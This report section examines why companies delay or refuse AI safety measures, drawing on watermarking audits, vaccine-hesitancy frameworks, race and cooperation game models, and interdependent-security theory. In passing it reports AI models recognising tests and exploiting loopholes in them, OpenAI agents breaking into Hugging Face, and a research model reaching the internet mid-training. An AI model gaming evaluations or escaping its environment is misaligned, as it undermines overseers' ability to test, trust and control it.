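Researchers can inspect some safeguards for themselves, such as the marking of AI-generated images with a label that people can see or a signal that software can read. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, made at least two images with each of 50 widely used systems, then checked the files, the systems' documentation and any available code. The table groups their results by type of system.

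| Kind of system | Systems tested | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company uses its own model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Company uses another developer's model through an online interface | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Open models and apps on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Company does not name the model it uses | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 19 (38%) | 9 (18%) |

Eight out of ten companies with their own models added a machine-readable mark, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems (28%). The first rate is close to the 84% that Wang and colleagues found for marking among the White House signatories that make images or sound. An audit limited to leading developers would have greatly overstated how common this safeguard is.

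These counts overstate how reliably the systems mark their images. Five of the 19 systems marked only some of their images. Twelve relied on metadata, information stored alongside the image, which anyone can remove and social media sites often strip automatically. Five of the nine systems with visible labels let users remove them, in some cases by paying for a subscription, so only four systems (8%) always showed a visible label.

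Some deployers' products lack watermarks that the model's developer had built in. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which publish popular open image models, add invisible watermarks to some of their models' output. Rijsbosch and colleagues could not detect the watermark in many products built on those models, although keeping it would have taken little effort.

The researchers may have missed some marks, since they could search only for watermarks that have a public detection tool. The count is also not weighted by use, so if the largest services produce most images, the share of images with a mark was higher than 38%.

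Marking practices have advanced since 2025. According to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), OpenAI now combines signed metadata with SynthID, an invisible watermark, and Google embeds SynthID in the output of two of its image models. *AI Watermarking* (2026) still describes marking across the industry as limited but growing. The European Union's AI Act has required machine-readable marks since 2 August 2026, with four more months for systems already on the market. The 38% figure comes from a period when marking was voluntary in the EU.

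### Why self-reports and outside checks differ

The developers in Gao and colleagues' survey described themselves as fairly active on safety, but outside researchers found little evidence of testing for most agents and no marks on the images from most image generators. These results do not directly contradict each other, because the survey measured people's habits and the other studies measured products.

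The image study is a small check on how much companies leave out of their public documents. Six of the systems carried invisible watermarks that their providers had not disclosed. But five of the six marked only some images, and the watermarks came from software that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use with their models, so the providers may have inherited them without deciding to adopt them.

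Self-reports have the opposite bias. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 people through Hugging Face and interviewed 13 of them, then found the other five interviewees through their own contacts. People who agree to spend an hour discussing their software's risks probably take more care than those who ignore the invitation. Respondents may also overstate their care, and nobody checked their answers against their products.

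Reported adoption can also overstate how often a safety measure is applied. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) studied how Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube label AI-generated posts. All four now apply labels automatically, so a survey of whether they label AI content would show 100% adoption. But only 33% of the deepfakes (realistic but false images or videos) that experts identified among posts on sensitive subjects had a label from the platform. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

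Deepfakes are difficult to detect, which could excuse some of this, so the researchers also uploaded material that still carried standard machine-readable marks from ten popular AI tools. The platforms labelled 61% of it. They also commonly removed the marks after upload, leaving anyone who later downloads the post with less to check.

Viewers thus depend on one company to add the mark and another to read it, and if both steps are only partly adopted, the combined effect can be weak. If 38% of AI images carried a mark and platforms labelled 61% of those, the marks would lead to labels on only about 23% of AI images. This figure is only an illustration, because the two percentages come from different years and different sets of tools.

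Platforms' performance seems to be improving. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that when the publication Indicator uploaded images and videos from Meta's, Google's and OpenAI's models earlier in 2026, YouTube labelled about half, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%. The tests used different tools, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. X has changed more visibly. According to a January 2026 briefing for the UK Parliament, it had no specific measures for labelling AI content apart from notes written by its users. By the summer it was applying labels automatically.

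## Why do organisations delay or refuse safety measures?

Organisations go without available safety measures for different reasons, which call for different responses. A company that considers a risk negligible needs better evidence of it, but one that fears losing customers to a faster competitor may already accept the evidence and still not act. Vaccine researchers have a well-known way of classifying people's reasons for delaying or refusing vaccines. It covers much of what AI companies and their staff report, but omits competition and responsibility shared by several firms.

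### The three Cs

The SAGE working group named complacency, convenience and confidence as three influences on vaccine hesitancy. *Beyond confidence* (Betsch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) gives the group's full definitions. People are complacent when they think the risk of a disease is low and see no need for a vaccine. Convenience covers availability, price, distance, the ability to understand the information, and the appeal of the service. Confidence means trust in the vaccine, in the health services that deliver it, and in the motives of the policymakers who decide which vaccines people need.

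Complacency, convenience and confidence can all affect whether an organisation adopts a safety measure. Suppose a shop runs a customer-service chatbot and has never tested it against prompt injection. Its managers may not expect an attack (complacency), may have no one on staff who can run the tests (convenience), or may doubt that the tests would catch a real attack (confidence).

The word "convenience" suggests that people can't be bothered, when the real obstacle may be that the nearest clinic is 50 miles away. Betsch and colleagues replace it with "constraints". For organisations, this category includes both lack of access and reluctance, and only the reluctance counts as hesitancy.

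Betsch and colleagues add two more Cs, calculation and collective responsibility. Calculation is an extensive search for information before deciding, which can lower uptake if the search turns up many critical sources. Large companies do this routinely, so it does little to distinguish them from one another. Collective responsibility is the willingness to get vaccinated to protect other people. It matters more for AI because much of the harm falls on people other than the company and its customers.

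The categories can't show how much each reason matters. Betsch and colleagues tested their questionnaire on nearly 2,800 people, and it was among the best of seven such measures, but the analyses explained only 20% to 40% of the variation in whether people had particular vaccinations.

### Low perceived risk

Organisations may delay or refuse safety measures out of complacency, but this is hard to prove. Saeri and colleagues found that most of the largest listed companies acknowledge no AI risks in their public documents, but a company can worry about a risk without writing about it. The people who build AI software do not seem complacent. In Gao and colleagues' survey, large majorities rated every safety concern as very or extremely important.

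Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues at the software company Red Hat offer an explanation that fits both findings. In *Building Trust* (2024), they write that security often lags years behind a new technology, and that the industry typically waits for a major incident before it corrects itself. On this account, people know about the danger in general but don't expect it to reach them soon. Sidhpurwala and colleagues base this claim on experience, not measurement. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is consistent with it, since the company tightened its controls after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But a public incident also brings outside pressure, so the timing doesn't prove that OpenAI had underestimated the risk.

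SAGE's definition of complacency covers people who have good reason to think themselves safe as well as people who are mistaken. A company can likewise be correct to estimate its risk as low if its AI system can do little damage.

### The alignment tax

AI researchers use "alignment tax" to mean whatever a developer gives up to make a model safer. The developer may lose performance, when a cautious model refuses harmless requests; time, when testing delays a release; or money, when safety work requires staff and computing power. Much of the debate about the size of this tax goes wrong because people measure one kind of loss and draw conclusions about another.

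Developers seldom publish figures on the overhead of safety measures. In one of the few recent examples, new monitoring added about 20% to OpenAI's computing overhead. The monitoring was part of an emergency response to a breach, and the overhead might fall once engineers have had time to make the monitoring efficient.

*Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*, an essay from the company AE Studio, argues that the tax can be low or even negative. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers first developed RLHF to make models less harmful, and the leading developers now use it because it makes a better product. The essay also lists ten research papers up to early 2025. In one, training a model to criticise wrong solutions improved its mathematical reasoning with only about 50,000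 examples. In another, Lin and colleagues averaged a model's weights from before and after RLHF, which gave the best balance between keeping its original abilities and making it safer.

The examples support a narrower conclusion than the essay draws. Lin and colleagues tried to reduce a loss of ability caused by RLHF, so their paper is evidence that a tax existed. Several of the other papers are about getting more mathematics problems right, which is useful but only loosely related to safety. None of the ten measures the cost of securing model weights, commissioning an independent audit or postponing a launch. AE Studio also does this kind of research and asks governments to fund it. One reader who replied to the essay worried that companies could collect such subsidies by presenting ordinary product research as safety work.

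The tax is probably lowest for measures that also make the product more reliable, which developers have a commercial reason to adopt anyway, and highest for measures that customers never notice. This would help explain why the White House signatories scored so badly on protecting model weights.

Employees also cite time and money most often when they talk to researchers. More than 120 of the 161 papers reviewed in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) mention that companies often give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other development. Tight deadlines led some teams to run only superficial checks for bias. Leaders often resisted employees who argued for responsible-AI work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Pressure to ship code quickly also discouraged several participants in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) from making the extra effort to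 use AI coding assistants securely.

This testimony is extensive but probably biased, because people who do safety work tend to think it deserves more resources. Many of the papers also concern fairness and documentation, so they are better evidence about everyday practice than about preparation for catastrophic risks.

### Pressure and inconvenience

Some safety measures go unused even though they cost little. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a simple model for such cases, in which a developer adopts a safety technique when the pressure to use it is greater than the inconvenience. The pressure can come from the company's leaders or employees, among others. The model assumes that the technique is competitive, meaning that using it would not make the company's AI system worse or much more expensive.

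A safety measure can still be very inconvenient. Suppose a safer way of training required engineers to write in a programming language less prone to bugs than Python. The new language might be just as good for the job, but the engineers would not want to rebuild the existing machine-learning tools, which are in Python. Other techniques require skills the company lacks. Machine-learning researchers also often dislike organising large groups of human raters, and may avoid methods that need them. A company may also have to maintain an independent red team, which attacks its systems to find weaknesses, and take that team's warnings seriously.

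In the model, a known technique can go unadopted for three reasons. The developer may care so little that it doesn't use even an easy technique. It may care somewhat but find the technique too troublesome. Or the technique may be uncompetitive, in which case even strong pressure on one company may not be enough to get it adopted. Research that makes a technique easier to use helps most in the second case and does little in the first.

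Rijsbosch and colleagues could not detect watermarks in many products built on open image models. This looks like an example of companies not caring. If keeping the watermarks took so little effort, the pressure to keep them must have been close to zero. But neither effort nor pressure has a unit, so almost any decision can be explained afterwards by saying that one was greater than the other. The model is more useful for choosing a remedy than for predicting what a particular company will do.

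### Doubts about the measures

Some organisations refuse a measure because they lack confidence in it. They think it is a bad measure, and they may have good reason to.

The simplest objection to a safety measure is that nobody has shown it works. Bengio and colleagues give this objection some support, reporting that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer could therefore spend months on an evaluation that misses a dangerous ability. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench useless measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

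Weak evidence is a better reason to run a trial than to do nothing. Developers are often the only organisations that can run one, since they control the models and the usage data. None of the nine companies in the Summer 2026 *AI Safety Index* had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model, and a company that hasn't done so can't rely heavily on the lack of evidence to justify inaction.

A second objection is that open release makes models safer. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that it lets many more people examine a system and find its faults. Much open-source software improves this way. The argument is weaker for faults that help criminals, because they can keep the old version after the developer publishes a corrected one. It also doesn't justify skipping measures before release, since a developer can remove dangerous material from the training data and test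 the finished model before publishing the weights.

The best-known refusals concern the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most capable models.

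OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole Code. Mistral did so even though its chief executive had joined other European business leaders earlier that month in asking the EU to delay parts of the AI Act for two years. Meta refused, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were an overreach.

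Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty is hard to assess, because Kaplan did not name the provisions he found unclear. A company that refuses the Code still has duties under the Act, and finding another way to demonstrate compliance could be even less certain. His complaint about scope is stronger, because if a voluntary code goes beyond the law, a company can obey the law and decline the rest. But Meta's direct competitors signed the same text, so it can't have been unworkable for a company of Meta's size.

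These decisions are also a poor guide to which safety measures a company uses. xAI rejected two chapters but accepted the one on safety, so it was not simply a refuser. Its signature doesn't show adoption either, because it had released Grok 4 without the test results its own draft framework led people to expect. Mistral accepted a broader set of written commitments than xAI did, but came last in the *AI Safety Index*.

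A more fundamental disagreement is about what kind of technology AI is. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to spread over decades because organisations are slow to change how they work. They note that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this amounted to 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deploying it rather than developing it. They warn that drastic measures designed to control a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

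Narayanan and Kapoor argue against some safety measures and for others. They want governments to regulate high-stakes uses of AI, and they cite a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A hospital could not use their essay to excuse skipping its own tests, but a developer could more fairly cite it when objecting to a pause in its research.

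The OpenAI research model that reached the internet in September 2026 was still in training, so at least some risk arises before deployment. This makes it harder to defend leaving safety measures until a product reaches customers. The incident was small, however, and does not show whether AI's larger effects will be slow.

### A model of a race

A company might take a danger seriously and have a safety measure that is effective and easy to use, but still leave it out because using it would let a competitor get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this situation mathematically.

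In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a ceiling *μ*. Each then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c − s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

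A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

The ceiling *μ* sets how much skill matters. When *μ* is 1, a team that abandons all precautions gains as much as it would by moving from the bottom of the skill range to the top. When *μ* is 2, it gains only half as much as it would from that move.

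Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. The calculation is easiest if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*.

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s × e* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*μ*.
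- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and those wins are now more dangerous. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. If *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose one fifth, and the chance rises to 80%.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore take greater risks than stronger ones in order to keep up.

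If every team has full information, only the gap *Δ* between the top two teams matters. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to set its safety lower than the leader's by *Δ*. The leader can therefore raise its safety to *Δ*/*e* before the second team finds it worthwhile to compete. With *e* = 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

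The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to several cases. The last three columns give the chance of disaster.

| Weight of skill (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Teams | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
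| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Risk falls when skill matters more and when teams mind less about losing. It usually rises with the number of teams, but it can fall when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

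Surprisingly, the model finds that the safest situation is one in which teams do not know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble. Many safety advocates want transparency, and this result gives a reason for caution about disclosing capabilities. The model does not cover disclosure of which safety measures a company uses.

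Later work also casts doubt on the result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep a moderate pace. The results probably differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once. In a race that unfolds over time, a firm can hold back on condition that its competitor does the same, but only if it can see what the competitor is doing.

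### How far the race model applies

In the model, a shortfall can arise even when every team understands the danger and has perfectly effective precautions. Better evidence and tools would not be enough to close it. How much of the actual shortfall the model explains depends on several assumptions.

The model assumes that safety always slows development, which is untrue of measures that also improve the product. It also assumes a single winner, which alone can cause a disaster, whereas in practice many companies release AI systems and any of them can do harm. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts every firm equally. Companies have even less reason to be careful than the model implies if most of the damage falls on the public, but more reason if it falls on the careless company's own reputation.

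How bad it is to lose also matters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes players who see coming second as an infinite loss and therefore race however large the possible catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counters that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. The dispute is largely about whether *e* in the older model is as high as the racers believe. If it is lower, some of them are taking risks against their own interests.

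People within a company can also have different priorities. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that managers may favour short-term revenue over long-term safety and that start-ups must worry about survival as well as market share. Both pressures would lead a company to choose less safety than its owners would if they looked further ahead.

### When cooperation is rational

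*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats the race as a problem that companies can sometimes solve. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time. Drug companies also profit from being early, but the paper argues that regulation, liability and market forces keep them from racing to the bottom on safety by making them pay for more of the harm they cause.

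Pressure from customers and regulators to adopt safety measures is weaker for AI. Neither group can easily judge how safe a complex model is. Many of the people a system harms are not customers, so they cannot punish the company by buying something else.

Askell and colleagues then consider two companies that each choose whether to develop AI responsibly. Let *p* be the probability that the other company will be responsible. The first company's payoff is *a* if both are responsible, *b* if only it is, *c* if only the other is, and *d* if neither is. Being responsible is rational when

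*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Five things therefore make cooperation more likely: more trust that the other company will cooperate (*p*), a larger benefit when both cooperate (*a*), a smaller loss for a company that is careful when its rival is not (*b*), a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival (*c*), and a worse outcome when both are careless (*d*).

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that two companies each get *a* = 9 if both are responsible and *d* = 4 if both are careless. If only one is careless, it gets *c* = 10 and the other gets *b* = 0. Each company then does better by being careless, whatever the other does, although both would prefer 9 each to 4 each. A penalty of 2 for carelessness lowers *c* to 8 and *d* to 2. Responsibility then becomes rational for a company that is more than two-thirds sure its rival will also be responsible.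 With a penalty of 3, the company needs to be only more than one-third sure. A moderate penalty can therefore work even if carelessness is still the better choice against a careless rival, provided that companies have some trust in one another.

This helps to explain why promises that depend on what competitors do are weak. A company can make such a promise more easily because it runs less risk of being careful alone. But competitors can see that the promise may lapse, which lowers trust. OpenAI made a different sort of commitment in 2018. It said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. That would remove the incentive to race at the most dangerous moment, although OpenAI would presumably judge for itself which project qualified.

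Askell and colleagues present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases. They note that being first is not always an advantage, since later entrants can learn from the leader's mistakes. They also expect real companies to do somewhat better than a game in which each company chooses only once would suggest, because companies interact repeatedly and can build trust or retaliate.

### Testing the race on people

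*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a simplified race in pairs. In each round, players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step. An Unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but increased their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

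The main comparison was between players whose risk could build up to 60% and players whose risk could build up to 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the greater risk would make people more careful, but it made no detectable difference. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either.

If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would also choose it rose by roughly 80% to 90%. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because race position had a statistically significant effect in only one of the two fullest analyses. Both findings were exploratory, since the researchers looked for them after their predictions had failed.

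The result gives some reason to think that a competitor's conduct can influence a decision more than the size of the danger does. But the players were individuals in a game and endangered only themselves. A company has lawyers, shareholders and a reputation, and much of the harm it causes falls on other people.

### When several firms share responsibility

Unclear responsibility may explain why a developer, a platform and a customer all leave out the same precaution. Competition can't explain this, because they are not rivals. Staufer and colleagues found no clear line of responsibility in such chains. Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe a related gap among models that anyone can download, where there often seems to be no process for deciding who owns a model and looks after it over its lifetime. As a result, nobody may be responsible for fixing a fault when someone discovers it.

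Refusing a safety measure can make sense for each company even when the measure would save them money collectively. Suppose a check costs $15,000 and would prevent $30,000 of expected losses, which fall equally on three companies. A company that paid for the check alone would spend $15,000 to save itself $10,000, so none of them does, although together they would come out $15,000 ahead. If one company were liable for the whole loss, it would pay for the check.

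Some companies skip a safety check because they wrongly assume someone else has run it, not because they have weighed the cost. A contract specifying who runs each test would prevent this misunderstanding and could also divide the cost.

### Which reasons have the best evidence

Competition is the reason most directly supported by company documents, because the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all take competitors' behaviour into account. But companies have a motive to give this reason, since blaming a rival looks better than admitting that a measure was expensive. OpenAI's pauses in 2026, while competitors kept going, also show that competition does not always determine what a company does.

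Lack of time and money is the next best-supported reason. Fewer official statements support it, but far more interviews do, and employees have less reason than their companies to prefer a flattering explanation. For deployers, it is probably the best-supported reason, because most of the documents about racing come from a handful of large developers.

Meta, xAI and Mistral have also publicly expressed doubts about the measures themselves. Their statements show what they objected to, but not whether they would have adopted the measures if someone had answered their objections. A small set of interviews and the way companies document their products support shared responsibility as an explanation. The evidence for complacency is weaker, because it comes mostly from what companies leave out of their reports.

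The more precise claims about racing remain theoretical. No one has measured enmity between AI developers or how much safety each gives up for a given gain in speed, so the race model's percentages are not forecasts. Its finding that information about capabilities makes a race more dangerous is also theoretical, and a government should not rely on it when deciding what developers must disclose.

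## How does an organisation's reluctance differ from a person's hesitancy?

Complacency, constraints and lack of confidence can hold back both people and organisations. The bigger differences are in who benefits from a precaution and how others' choices affect its value. Someone whose neighbours are all vaccinated has less need of a vaccine, whereas a company with careless partners may gain little from its own care, because harm can still reach it through those partners. Formal models of these two situations differ on whether one party's caution encourages caution in others.

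### The vaccination game

Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the theory of games*, analyse parents' decisions about childhood vaccines. Each parent weighs the risk of the vaccine against the risk of the disease, which depends on how many other children are immune.

The relative risk, *r*, is the harm expected from the vaccine divided by the harm expected from an infection. Molina and Earn (2015), in *Game theory of pre-emptive vaccination before bioterrorism or accidental release of smallpox*, put the chance of dying from the smallpox vaccine at about one in a million and the chance of dying from smallpox at 30%, so *r* is about 0.000003. But parents act on the risks they perceive, and a scare can make *r* seem much larger.

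Let *π* be the probability that an unvaccinated child ever catches the disease. Vaccination is the better choice if *π* is greater than *r*, and the worse choice if it is smaller. Coverage therefore reaches equilibrium when *π* = *r*.

To calculate *π*, suppose the disease circulates at a steady level, and let *R*₀ be the reproduction number when nobody is immune. Each infected person must infect exactly one other, which happens when a share 1/*R*₀ of the population is still susceptible. If susceptible people die at the same rate as everyone else, then 1/*R*₀ of all people reach the end of their lives without vaccination or infection. They all come from the unvaccinated share, 1 − *p*, where *p* is coverage. The proportion of unvaccinated people who escape infection is therefore 1/(*R*₀(1 − *p*)), and the rest catch the disease:

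*π* = 1 − 1/(*R*₀(1 − *p*)).

Setting *π* equal to *r* and solving for *p* gives the equilibrium coverage:

*p* = 1 − 1/(*R*₀(1 − *r*)).

With *R*₀ = 3 and *r* = 0.1, coverage settles at 63%, below the 67% needed for herd immunity. As coverage approaches 67%, an unvaccinated child's risk of infection falls towards zero, so even a very small vaccine risk outweighs it. Bauch and Earn conclude that self-interest might prevent a vaccine from eradicating a disease.

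The calculation assumes a perfect vaccine. *Social vs. individual age-dependent costs of imperfect vaccination* (2023) reaches a similar result for imperfect vaccines, as long as they are effective enough.

The gap in this example is only four percentage points, and it would be less than one point if *r* were 0.01. Free-riding on other people's immunity therefore explains a large shortfall only if people think the vaccine is fairly dangerous compared with the disease. If *r* reached 0.67, nobody would vaccinate.

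### Interdependent security

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, study firms that can suffer harm through one another. Their main example is an airline deciding whether to screen its passengers' luggage. In 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. The bag containing it had travelled from Malta through Frankfurt and London, and neither Frankfurt nor London had inspected it. An airline could screen every bag that its own passengers check in and still lose an aircraft to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline.

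The simplest version of the model has two identical firms. A firm without precautions has a probability *p* of causing its own loss and a probability *q* of passing a loss to the other firm. The loss is *L* and precautions cost *c*. Precautions remove the firm's own risk, but they can't stop a loss passed on by the other firm. A firm can suffer the loss only once.

- If the other firm invests in precautions, a firm pays *c* for investing and expects to lose *pL* if it doesn't. It should invest if *c* is below *pL*.
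- If the other firm does not invest, a firm that invests pays *c* and still expects to lose *qL*. A firm that doesn't invest expects to lose *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*. It should invest only if *c* is below *p*(1 − *q*)*L*.

If *p* = *q* = 0.2 and *L* = 1,000, a firm will pay up to 200 for precautions when the other firm invests, but only up to 160 when it doesn't. The table gives a firm's total expected cost when precautions cost 180.

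| | Other firm invests | Other firm does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| This firm invests | 180 | 380 |
| This firm does not invest | 200 | 360 |

When precautions cost between 160 and 200, each firm does best by copying the other, so the firms can settle into both being careful or both being careless. Each pays twice as much when both are careless as when both are careful, but neither would gain by taking precautions alone, so they need a credible assurance that both will act.

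When precautions cost between 200 and 360, each firm saves money by being careless whatever the other does, as in the earlier example based on Askell and colleagues' model. Assurance is not enough to change this, so a government would need to impose a fine or offer a subsidy.

A temporary rise in cost can also cause a lasting drop in investment. Suppose both firms invest at a cost of 180, the cost rises to 210, and both stop. When the cost returns to 180, neither will restart alone. Bauch and Earn similarly find that vaccination coverage is relatively hard to restore after a scare, even if people come to see the vaccine as much safer.

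The problem can be much worse with more firms, depending on how the harm spreads. A bomb can destroy only one aircraft, but a computer virus can infect every machine on a network. With ten firms and the same values of *p*, *q* and *L*, a firm whose nine partners take no precautions would pay up to 163 to prevent a bomb. It would pay only 27 to prevent a virus, because one of the other nine would probably infect it anyway. A faulty AI component that many companies copy would be more like the virus.

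### Why the models disagree

A vaccine protects against infections that other people pass on, so it is more useful when others are unvaccinated. But an airline's check-in screening is less useful when other airlines are careless, because it doesn't check bags that come from them.

AI safety measures can be of either kind. Suppose a travel company's AI agent exchanges messages with hotels' agents. A filter that detects malicious instructions in incoming messages works like a vaccine, and the company needs it most when hotels neglect their own security. Testing the company's own agent for faults is more like screening at check-in, because a hotel's faulty agent could still cause a loss.

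The division between people and organisations is imperfect. Kunreuther and Heal also apply their model to residents of a block of flats deciding whether to install sprinklers. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, a review of such models, notes that vaccination can become a coordination problem, depending on the disease, the vaccine and social norms. Organisations are more likely to face a coordination problem when they depend on one another's systems and can't check everything they receive.

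### Who benefits from the precaution

A vaccinated person pays for the vaccine and gets much of the benefit, but when an AI company pays for safety measures, much of the benefit can go to people who are not its customers.

The vaccination formula can show how much this matters. Let *r* now be the cost of a safety measure divided by the harm a company would itself suffer without it. Suppose *r* is 0.1 when companies bear all the harm they cause. If they bear only 20% of it, *r* rises to 0.5, because the measure costs the same but saves them a fifth as much. With *R*₀ = 3, equilibrium coverage falls from 63% to 33%. If companies bear less than 15% of the harm, coverage falls to zero.

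This arithmetic is an illustration, not an estimate of AI adoption. It assumes that harm spreads like an infection, and nobody has measured what share of AI harm companies bear.

LoJack, for example, is a hidden tracking device for cars. Because thieves can't tell which cars have it, it deters them from stealing other cars too. Kunreuther and Heal cite a 1998 study by Ayres and Levitt, who found that people who installed LoJack received less than 10% of its total benefit to society. Many owners would therefore decline the device even though its benefit to society was well above its cost.

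Liability can narrow this gap. In the two-firm example, if the other firm had already invested, a firm that had to pay for losses it passed on would spend up to 400 on precautions instead of 200. Kunreuther and Heal warn that proving who caused a loss can be slow and expensive. Investigators took months to trace the Lockerbie bomb to a particular bag. Tracing a fraud to one of several AI models could also be difficult, especially if the fraudster ran an open model on his own computer.

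The vaccination formula also fits AI companies poorly because it assumes so many small players that no single decision changes total coverage, whereas one large developer can change it considerably. *Herd immunity and a vaccination game* describes a group of three in which one person is infected and herd immunity needs only one of the other two to be vaccinated. Each would vaccinate if certain the other wouldn't, and would free-ride if certain the other would. In one equilibrium, one vaccinates and the other doesn't, but because the two are identical, nothing determines which of them should do it. In another, both choose at random. For a handful of large AI companies, the theory may therefore give several possible levels of coverage and no way to choose between them.

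### Differences inside and between organisations

In both models, the decision-maker is a single mind that either takes a precaution or doesn't. This simplification is reasonable for a person deciding whether to get vaccinated, but less so for a company.

| | Person and vaccine | Organisation and AI safety measure |
|---|---|---|
| Main beneficiary | The vaccinated person, then others | Often people outside the organisation |
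| Effect of others' adoption | Usually less reason to act | More reason to act if careless partners can pass on harm |
| Who decides | The person or a parent | Managers, engineers, lawyers and others with different aims |
| Extent of adoption | A countable number of doses | Can vary between products, customers and languages |
| Reversal | Nobody can withdraw a dose, though immunity may fade | The organisation can often switch the measure off |
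| Evidence of adoption | A health service can record it | Mostly the organisation's own account |
| Weight of one decision | Small in a large population | Can affect a large share of all use |

Within a company, the people who want a safety measure are often not the ones who bear the burden of it. A security team may want to delay a launch when the sales team has already promised customers a date. The company's decision then depends on which group has more influence, and it can change when a manager leaves, even if nobody has learned anything new about the risk. An outsider trying to persuade the company may be talking to people who already agree but have no authority.

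Departments can also discourage one another from taking precautions. Kunreuther and Heal point out that one division can bankrupt a firm, as when a single trader in Singapore destroyed the British bank Barings. If a division expects others to take such risks, it gains less from being careful. An AI developer's security team may likewise see little point in guarding the main copy of a model's weights if researchers keep other copies on poorly protected machines.

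#### Policies that do not change practice

Decoupling means adopting a policy on paper without changing daily practice. In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt the formal structures society expects of them to look legitimate, then keep those structures separate from daily work when the two conflict.

An organisation can adopt a policy and fail to carry it out, which is called decoupling, without anyone lying, whereas a person who falsely claims to be vaccinated has to lie. The people who write the policy may sincerely expect their colleagues to follow it, but those colleagues may never have had the time or money to do so. xAI promised to share safety results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. This fits the pattern, but outsiders can't tell whether the company decided to ignore the promise or failed to organise the work.

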